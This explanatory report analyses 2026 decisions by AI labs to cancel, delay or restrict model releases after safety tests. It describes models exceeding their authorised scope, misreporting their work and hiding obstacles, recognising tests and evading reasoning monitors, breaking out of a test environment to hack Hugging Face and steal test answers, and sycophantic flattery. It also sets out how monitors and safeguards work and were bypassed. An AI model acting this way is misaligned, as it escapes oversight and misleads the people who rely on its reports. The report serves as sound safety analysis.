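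This suggests a real improvement. However, Anthropic based its judgement on tests that were similar but not identical to Apollo's, so the results for the two versions aren't directly comparable.

Apollo advised against releasing an early version of the model. Anthropic released a later version, so it neither cancelled the product nor ignored the advice. There is no good evidence that the advice delayed the launch. Anthropic had not announced a date, and developers routinely train several versions of a model before choosing one.

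### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was meant to do harder tasks with less human help.

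According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other measured whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

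When an agent does something it wasn't authorized to do and also fails to report it, the combination is worse than either fault alone. Suppose a manager asks an agent to update the prices on a company's website. The agent can't log in, so it uses a colleague's password that it found in a shared folder. If it reports this, the manager can change the password and tell the colleague, but if it says only that the prices are up to date, nobody knows there is anything to fix. The fault also matters more in a model meant to work with less supervision, because people will check fewer of its steps.

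OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it also received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Comparing a model with the previous one helps catch a decline, but it doesn't establish that either model is safe.

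The evidence that testing stopped this release is strong compared with the other cases. OpenAI said so immediately, and a senior employee named the two evaluations. But the tests were internal, so the case does not show that outside red teamers can stop a release.

The decision was also easier for OpenAI than it might seem. It had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks earlier, after a delay that The Next Web (2026) attributes to concern about the model's hacking ability. It had also added two smaller models the week before the cancellation. The decision may also have helped OpenAI's reputation. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places it within a wider push in the industry to slow down increasingly autonomous systems until safety measures catch up. A company with no recent model to sell would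 have found the same decision much harder, though this doesn't mean that the safety concerns were a pretext.

After cancelling the launch, OpenAI planned to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the same base model for further research, according to a summary of the Journal's report by Davis (2026). Cancelling a launch protects customers, but a model that exceeds its authority can also do damage inside the company that built it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said it had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of such models, along with monitoring of everything they do. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed that evaluation.

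### How outside experts reacted

Three academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but disagreed about what should happen next.

Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, wanted independent oversight because outsiders could not tell how OpenAI had made its choice. He also warned that training a model to do better on the test that revealed a fault may not fix the underlying problem. For example, a model could learn not to use other people's passwords in the test but still use their open browser sessions in real work.

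Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, and argued that "slowing down AI development isn't the point". Barez was more sympathetic to a slowdown and saw momentum for an agreement among developers. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, took a middle position, arguing that companies should slow deployment when they have not dealt with such risks but continue the research needed to understand them. This is close to what OpenAI said it would do with GPT-6.1 Astra.

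Baronchelli found it strange that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a fair criticism of low expectations, but it leaves out that the law sets standards for brakes and a regulator can order a recall. OpenAI chose both the tests for GPT-6.1 Astra and the score it had to reach, so the comparison supports the outside rules that Barez and Newman-Griffis wanted.

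Baronchelli also pointed out that tests of a single agent can't always predict how a group will behave. A small tendency to overstep could grow when agents pass work to each other, because each may treat the previous agent's unauthorised action as permission. But Baronchelli acknowledged that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

### Did GPT-6.2 Astra fix the two faults?

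OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 50 days after the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra model. It is unclear whether the new model is a repaired version of the cancelled one. OpenAI did not abandon the 6.1 series altogether. On 26 October, it published a system card for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

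OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model hides an obstacle that kept it from doing its work properly. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that resemble agents' work, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done.

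| Fault | GPT-6.1 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the authorised scope | Worse | Probably similar |
| Misreporting its own work | Worse | Worse at disclosing obstacles |

The entry for scope is only "probably similar" because the summary groups most of the tests together. If that entry is right, the extra weeks brought OpenAI back to the level it had reached in early September.

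The result for reporting is harder to reconcile with the cancellation. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its actions less accurately than GPT-6 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also less forthcoming than GPT-6 Astra. The two decisions could still be consistent if GPT-6.2 Astra is far more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra and only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, or if leaving out an obstacle is less serious than what GPT-6.1 Astra did. Outsiders can't judge this unless OpenAI publishes GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests.

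Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by The New Stack that the model's rate of hiding failed coding work had doubled in OpenAI's testing. Owen notes that the headline omits which model GPT-6.2 Astra was compared with, though the system card suggests it was probably GPT-6 Astra. How much a doubling matters depends on the starting rate. If a programmer gives an agent 20 tasks a day, a rise from 1% to 2% would mean one misleading report every two and a half days instead of every five. A rise from 10% to 20% would mean four a day instead of two.

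Other results in the system card make the reassuring ones less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that can tell a test from real work may stay within its limits only when tested. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI's position is getting worse. This is plausible, but the scores can't establish it, because a model may notice a test and behave as it would have anyway.

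Early reports after the launch also suggested that the model went beyond the scope of its tasks. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes "mission creep" as common and most feedback on the model as negative. One writer's impressions and a selection of users' comments are weaker evidence than a controlled test, but they come from real tasks, which give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Altman praised the new models' intelligence but acknowledged that OpenAI had "more work ahead" to make them nice to work with, and said it would prioritize this in its next releases.

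## Why were some of 2026's most capable models released only to selected users?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from everyone, but in 2026 companies more often finished a powerful model and released it only to users they selected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did this with models that were good at finding flaws in software. That ability can help criminals break into programs as well as help security teams repair them, so the companies gave the models to defenders first.

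The selected users had only a short head start. Anthropic released a similarly capable model to the public nine weeks after it announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to its customers after 13 days. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but the company did not say how many had been fixed. Versions with few safeguards have stayed restricted for much longer.

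### Why defenders went first

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has released a fix. A defender who finds the flaw first gives the maker a chance to write a patch that users can install, whereas an attacker who finds it first leaves everyone who runs the program exposed until somebody notices. Attacks already often begin before a patch exists, which is why the mean time to exploit can be negative. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, puts it at minus seven days, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

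Companies usually filter out dangerous requests, but in cybersecurity a dangerous request can be identical to a harmless one. For example, a user might ask for a working attack on a publicly known security flaw. A security team needs one to check that its fix works, while a thief could use it against a company that hasn't installed the fix.

In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz argues that nobody can cleanly separate offensive from defensive ability, because a model is either highly skilled at writing secure code or it isn't. This is probably right about the underlying skill, but a company can also ask who the user is and whose computers they are testing, facts it can't reliably learn from the request.

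### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It could find and exploit zero-days without human help, according to *Project Glasswing*, a third-party digest of the system card. It also did so well on standard hacking exercises that they could no longer measure its limits.

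Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic as saying it formed Glasswing "because of capabilities we've observed in a new frontier model", which directly links the restriction to these findings.

Mythos Preview also differed from most of the earlier cases because the danger came from something the model did well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to its general skill with complex software. Engineers can try to train a model not to copy users' voices, but they can't easily remove Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws without making it a worse programmer.

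The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, sectors the first group had covered poorly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

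Anthropic also promised all customers Mythos-class models within weeks, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026). But in the same announcement, it said a general release would require "highly robust safeguards" that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similar in ability to Mythos Preview, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on 2 June, or Anthropic may have settled for weaker ones than it had described. Within days, the US government ordered the company to suspend the model, so the public's first period of access was even shorter than the selected users' head start.

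Anthropic released Mythos 5 alongside Fable 5. Mythos 5 lacked Fable 5's strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it. From then on, Anthropic sold the same capabilities in two forms, a filtered version for the public and a less filtered one for users it had vetted.

### OpenAI's three levels of access

OpenAI started from the opposite end. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026 with its usual safeguards, and two weeks later, on 7 May, gave selected defenders a version that refused less. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels:

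| Level | Who can use it | An attack demonstration for a published flaw | A test of that attack on a live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Refuses, and offers safer help | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Writes it | Refuses, and offers safer checks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Not shown | Carries it out |

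(The last two columns describe OpenAI's own examples, which are illustrations and not measured refusal rates.)

OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The limited release loosened a restriction for a few people and was not prompted by an alarming test result. Anthropic, by contrast, had withheld a new model from nearly everyone.

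OpenAI's approach helps many more defenders, because a small security team can use the public model immediately and apply for the middle level of access. But it also relies on the public model's filters from the first day, and experts at the UK's AI Security Institute had defeated those filters with custom software.

OpenAI set no date for ending the restriction. It expected to broaden access as it got better at verifying users, limiting them to approved work and spotting misuse. (It later gave GPT-6 Astra a brief limited release as well.)

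### Google's specialised models

On 21 July 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of an existing public model with extra training in finding and fixing software flaws. Only governments and trusted partners could use it, through a code-repair agent called CodeMender. Google said it restricted access because of "the dual-use nature of this technology" (announcement quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*).

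Google's published test gives only modest support for treating the two versions so differently. In V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, the restricted model found 55 confirmed flaws, about 17% more than the 47 found by the public Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ten of its flaws had been missed by both the public model and Claude Opus 4.6, and one severe flaw can be enough for an attacker. But a criminal using the public model would already have had most of the restricted model's ability to find flaws.

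TechRepublic noted that Google had published no selection criteria or date for a general release. In September, Google moved its restricted models into a more formal scheme, the Fairwind Program, and added a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

### Thirteen days of Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon was a broader case because it was Google's new flagship model for programming and office work as well as security. On 30 September 2026, Google said it would not release the model to the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Fairwind members got it without cyber guardrails, while developers, companies and consumers had to wait (Zorz, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026). Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide (Kovacs, 2026).

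Argon became generally available on 13 October, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The notes also list a second version, Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive, which only approved Fairwind members can use.

The main visible change over the two weeks was therefore that Google offered the public a separate version and kept the permissive one for defenders. The release notes don't mention any test result or new safeguard that made the wider release possible. Google also published a post on the model's safety that day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

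Google probably planned the wait as a stage in the launch. Its announcement on 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), already described the model as "rolling out soon". Google had also decided that paying API customers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan would get access next, though it gave no date (Kanchwala, 2026). The hospital flaw shows why defenders might want the model early, but nothing Google announced suggests that a red-team finding determined how long other users had to wait.

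| Model | Restricted from | First users | What the public got | Length of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | Fable 5, with similar ability and more safeguards | Nine weeks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May 2026 | Defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5, already public | No end date given |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July 2026 | Governments and trusted partners | Gemini 3.5 Flash, already public | No end date given |
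| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Fairwind members | Argon, without the permissive settings | 13 days |

### How the companies check users

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical work. Members may give access only to their own security teams, must track which employees use the model, and can't share or resell it. They may simulate attacks or take malicious software apart, but only for defence or academic research.

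OpenAI vets individuals as well as organisations. It requires a phishing-resistant login, so a criminal can't get in just by tricking a user into revealing a password. Even users approved for its middle level of access can't get help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

Anthropic required the new Glasswing members to meet its security standards. It now also keeps users' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse, though some customers with stricter privacy arrangements can avoid this.

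These checks are better at verifying who users are than at predicting what they will do. A bank's security engineer could pass every check in May and use the model to attack a former employer in August. Monitoring might catch that if the AI company can distinguish the attack from the engineer's normal work, which also involves attacking computers.

Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes a US executive order under which developers can voluntarily give federal agencies confidential access to some models for up to 30 days before vetted defenders and other trusted partners get it. The agencies use classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to qualify.

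### How many flaws did the head start fix?

Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in eight weeks, which is strong evidence that they put the model to use. If all of those flaws had stayed unknown until criminals had a similar model, the result could have been much worse.

A flaw is still dangerous after a defender finds it. Someone has to confirm it, tell the software's maker, and write and test a patch, which users then have to install. Anthropic said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and that it was moving its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

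The first 50 partners found an average of about 200 serious flaws each, or 25 a week. A partner that could repair ten a week would have fixed 80 by early June and still had 120 left. The real numbers surely varied widely, and some partners also used the model to write patches. Still, finding flaws faster can easily leave a longer list of known, unrepaired ones, which would be very valuable to a thief.

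The time allowed also looks short by industry standards. Researchers who report a flaw commonly give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Mythos Preview's partners had 63 days before Fable 5 came out, and Argon's had 13. A browser maker can send a patch to most users in that time, but a hospital may need longer just to schedule downtime for a machine that patients depend on.

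Google has provided less evidence. By late July, it had not published how many of Flash Cyber's patches maintainers accepted, how often the model raised false alarms, or whether its repairs broke anything else.

### The advantage for large organisations

Glasswing's launch partners were mostly very large companies. Some, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could also give them an edge over smaller competitors. Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members by June, at most 0.1% of that number.

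The choice is easier to defend if the aim is to protect people quickly. A fix to Apple's or Microsoft's software reaches a small business that has never heard of Glasswing, provided it installs updates. A dentist with an ordinary laptop probably gains more from Microsoft having the model than from having it herself. The argument fails for software few people use, such as a program a contractor wrote for a single town's water supply, because nobody at Apple will check it and an attacker with a capable model might.

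Open-source projects are the hardest case because volunteers often maintain code that large companies depend on. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner, and the $4 million in donations was for this kind of work, but too many bug reports can still overwhelm a volunteer. Anthropic said it was trying to make the reports easier to sort and act on.

Access has become broader and cheaper since the spring. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, starts at $8 and $40, which is 68% less. Security teams can also apply for looser safeguards on several of Anthropic's public models. Google's scheme is less open to outsiders, since Google tells applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team.

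### How soon rivals caught up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, released a month after Mythos Preview, already performed about as well on tests of cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*.

The gap may have been even shorter. OpenAI did not try to make GPT-5.5-Cyber much more capable than GPT-5.5, which went on public sale about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. If both statements are right, by late April anyone could use a model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic was withholding, though with filters. Equal benchmark scores don't guarantee equal results against real companies, but this seriously weakens the case for nine weeks of exclusivity.

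Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber on one of its smaller, cheaper models. By September, it had scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code, and beaten a Claude Mythos model, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*.

Restricting a model gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get the same ability. Rivals' progress limits that time, but even a six-month head start is useful because the repaired flaws stay repaired. Willison supported the restriction even though he expected other developers to match the model before long. OpenAI and Google also restricted their own permissive versions, so criminals did not automatically gain the ability when a rival caught up. The head start would end if a developer with no such policy released an equally capable model.

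### Access that leaks

Evidence of unauthorised access to the restricted models is limited. *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel, links to a report that unauthorised users had accessed Claude Mythos. That report's headline is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't establish how they got in, how long they had access or whether they attacked anyone.

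Giving more defenders access increases the danger because it also creates more accounts that criminals could take over. In a hypothetical example, if 200 organisations each gave 20 employees access, there would be 4,000 accounts. If criminals took over one in every 1,000 accounts each year, they would get four.

A stolen account is much less serious than a stolen copy of the model, because the company can see what the thief asks for and close the account, perhaps within hours. A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without any monitoring.

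Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, mainly cybersecurity and biology. On a test of scientific research, where those safeguards occasionally intervened, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so most researchers would lose little by using the public version. But anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards effectively gains access to Mythos without being vetted.

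The same is increasingly true of Anthropic's other public models. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a simulated cyberattack test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users.

### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers it uses to detect misuse. Anthropic had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had already delayed some launches.

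The quality of a model's filters is a more sensible test for general release than whether a few weeks have passed. If the public and restricted versions share one model, the filters determine how much of its ability a criminal can reach. Waiting also gives defenders time, but it improves the filters only if engineers use that time to work on them.

Amodei's statement is good evidence that Anthropic held back products because of a test result. He gave no failure rate and didn't define the standard, so it is hard to judge how serious the result was. The filters could be missing too many attacks, or blocking so many legitimate programmers that customers would object. In June, Anthropic had said that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was "a major challenge".

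The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic can still give new models to vetted organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview. The company also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait two weeks before using new frontier models to help train later ones.

Anthropic separately delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Johnson's headline applied the six weeks to a model's release, but the delay did not keep a finished model from customers, because the model didn't exist yet. Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress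 on safety and security by January.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents such steps as part of a "Race to the Top", in which one company's careful practices put pressure on others to match them. It also calls for laws that would require testing and slow the most advanced development. Johnson reported that Amodei did not intend Anthropic to act alone while competitors passed it. If competitors keep releasing stronger models, Anthropic will have to choose between its standard for the filters and its place in the market.

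## When did companies launch despite what testers had found?

OpenAI has gone ahead with releases at least three times when testers or staff had given it reasons to wait. In May 2024, it launched GPT-4o's text functions after squeezing its tests for catastrophic risks into a week. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that some expert testers thought seemed slightly off, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated Critical for hacking ability and found harder to monitor than earlier models. Anthropic's pause in November 2026, by contrast, kept finished models from the public because a safeguard had fallen short.

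The hacking result had the most effect because OpenAI already had a rule requiring stronger safeguards at that level. It had no such rule for flattery in 2025, and it has published no limit on how difficult a model may become to monitor.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Staff completed the tests in one week, although some employees complained. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and one of the three people said the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

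OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. It also pointed out that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". Both sides therefore agree that the tests were done in a week, but disagree about whether that was enough time.

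The same employee said he had agreed with OpenAI's leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. This makes the party look less reckless, since OpenAI expected to have a model to launch either way. His team also rehearsed the tests for weeks and had people in several cities ready to run them.

But preparation doesn't fully make up for a short test. If the tests end on Friday, testers who get a strange result on Thursday have little time to find the cause. OpenAI had also warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse them.

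The article is good evidence that the process was rushed, but not that the model was dangerous. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody quoted in the article described a dangerous ability that the tests had found or missed. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on long-term AI risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, also complained of rushed safety work, but he had left in February, before these tests.

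External red teaming of GPT-4o continued after the launch, but its last phase focused on audio and video functions that OpenAI had not yet released. Red teamers were still testing the API version when OpenAI published the system card that August.

OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Its preparedness employee said the team had told itself, "Let's not do it again."

### The update that flattered its users

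OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too eager to please, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

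Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model "generally looked good". People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. But OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off.

These testers were judging the model's manner, not trying to break it, so this was not red teaming in the usual sense. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The account by Hill and Valentino-DeVries suggests a clearer warning, since three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

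OpenAI chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

### Why the numbers won

The user trial was badly suited to detecting flattery, because a model that has learned to please users is likely to do well when they judge its answers. OpenAI had partly trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that its changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. It then judged the update partly by whether users liked the answers.

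Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. Suppose 1,000 people try a new version, which flatters 997 of them harmlessly and encourages the other three to stop taking their medication. Most people might prefer it to the old version, and the three might give it a thumbs-up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so at the same rate it would encourage 1.5 million people to stop taking their medication.

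The testers had no measurement of their own to weigh against the trial's results, because OpenAI's launch checks did not measure sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, so such a test was feasible. OpenAI had also been studying emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The subject had come up in 2024 with voice mode, and some of the red teamers who tested that feature had told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when testing ended. But OpenAI had not made this research part of its launch process.

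Business goals probably added to the pressure. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial were more likely to return to the new version every day. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success. OpenAI says it watches this rate because it shows people find the product useful, but people may also return because a chatbot flatters them.

### What OpenAI changed after the withdrawal

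By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the update was behaving badly. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users, while tests for problems such as deception had mainly tracked progress. The company also committed to acting on testers' impressions even when user trials looked good, and said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

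The new rule was an improvement because testers would no longer need a statistic to justify a delay. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own work, which is consistent with the rule. But OpenAI had measured that fault, so the cancellation doesn't show that a tester's unease alone could now stop a launch.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but this did not solve the problem. Altman said that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. It released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August.

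Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some of the cases involved weeks or months of conversation, so an update that was fully available for only about three days can't account for all of them. The cases are more relevant to OpenAI's decision to keep using the March version.

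OpenAI still had an incentive to increase ChatGPT use. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users and circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What OpenAI knew about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI knew much more about Astra's dangers before launching it on 3 September 2026. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

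OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts told Astra to find a way to break into a widely used browser but didn't suggest how. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that worked on a version without some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security lab, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI was right to choose the higher rating, because a single working attack on a popular browser can affect a huge number of people.

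The other main finding was that Astra had become harder to monitor. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI checks this text for signs of misbehaviour, but the text had become a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. Much of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

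The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that Astra could solve much harder maths problems than its predecessor without writing out any reasoning, and that it had more control over the reasoning it did write. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors.

These results came soon after two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, broke out of an internal test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal answers to a test. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts think those models may already have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policies required it to pause development.

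### The safeguards and the move to paying users

OpenAI acted on the Critical rating. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, the company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back some larger training runs until 28 August.

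It added or improved several safeguards:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more.
- A new monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions as it works, and can pause or end a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions.
- Only vetted users can get help with most advanced security work. In one test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate an attack under its normal safeguards, and 92% under the settings for vetted defenders.

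Four private red-teaming organisations tried to defeat the safeguards, and none found a bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new ways to get help with attacks, and the company said it had addressed them.

The monitor is a sensible addition, but it relies partly on the model's reasoning, which OpenAI had just found less informative. It also checks the model's actions, which helps with obvious damage such as deleted files but helps less when deliberately poor work looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI warned that harmful actions could occur before the monitor intervened, because it runs alongside the model and doesn't approve each step in advance.

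OpenAI first released Astra to selected organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that this was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". Such a short head start protected the public much less than the safeguards on the general version did.

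When OpenAI extended Astra to paying users, people complained about delay as well as danger. Notebookcheck reported that on 4 September Altman called the rollout "messy" because subscribers were still waiting for a model their plans were supposed to include. Plus subscribers could use Astra for agent tasks and coding, and Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, could also use it in ordinary chats. By the end of the month, OpenAI was also using Astra to run its dots.

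### Is Astra better aligned than its predecessor?

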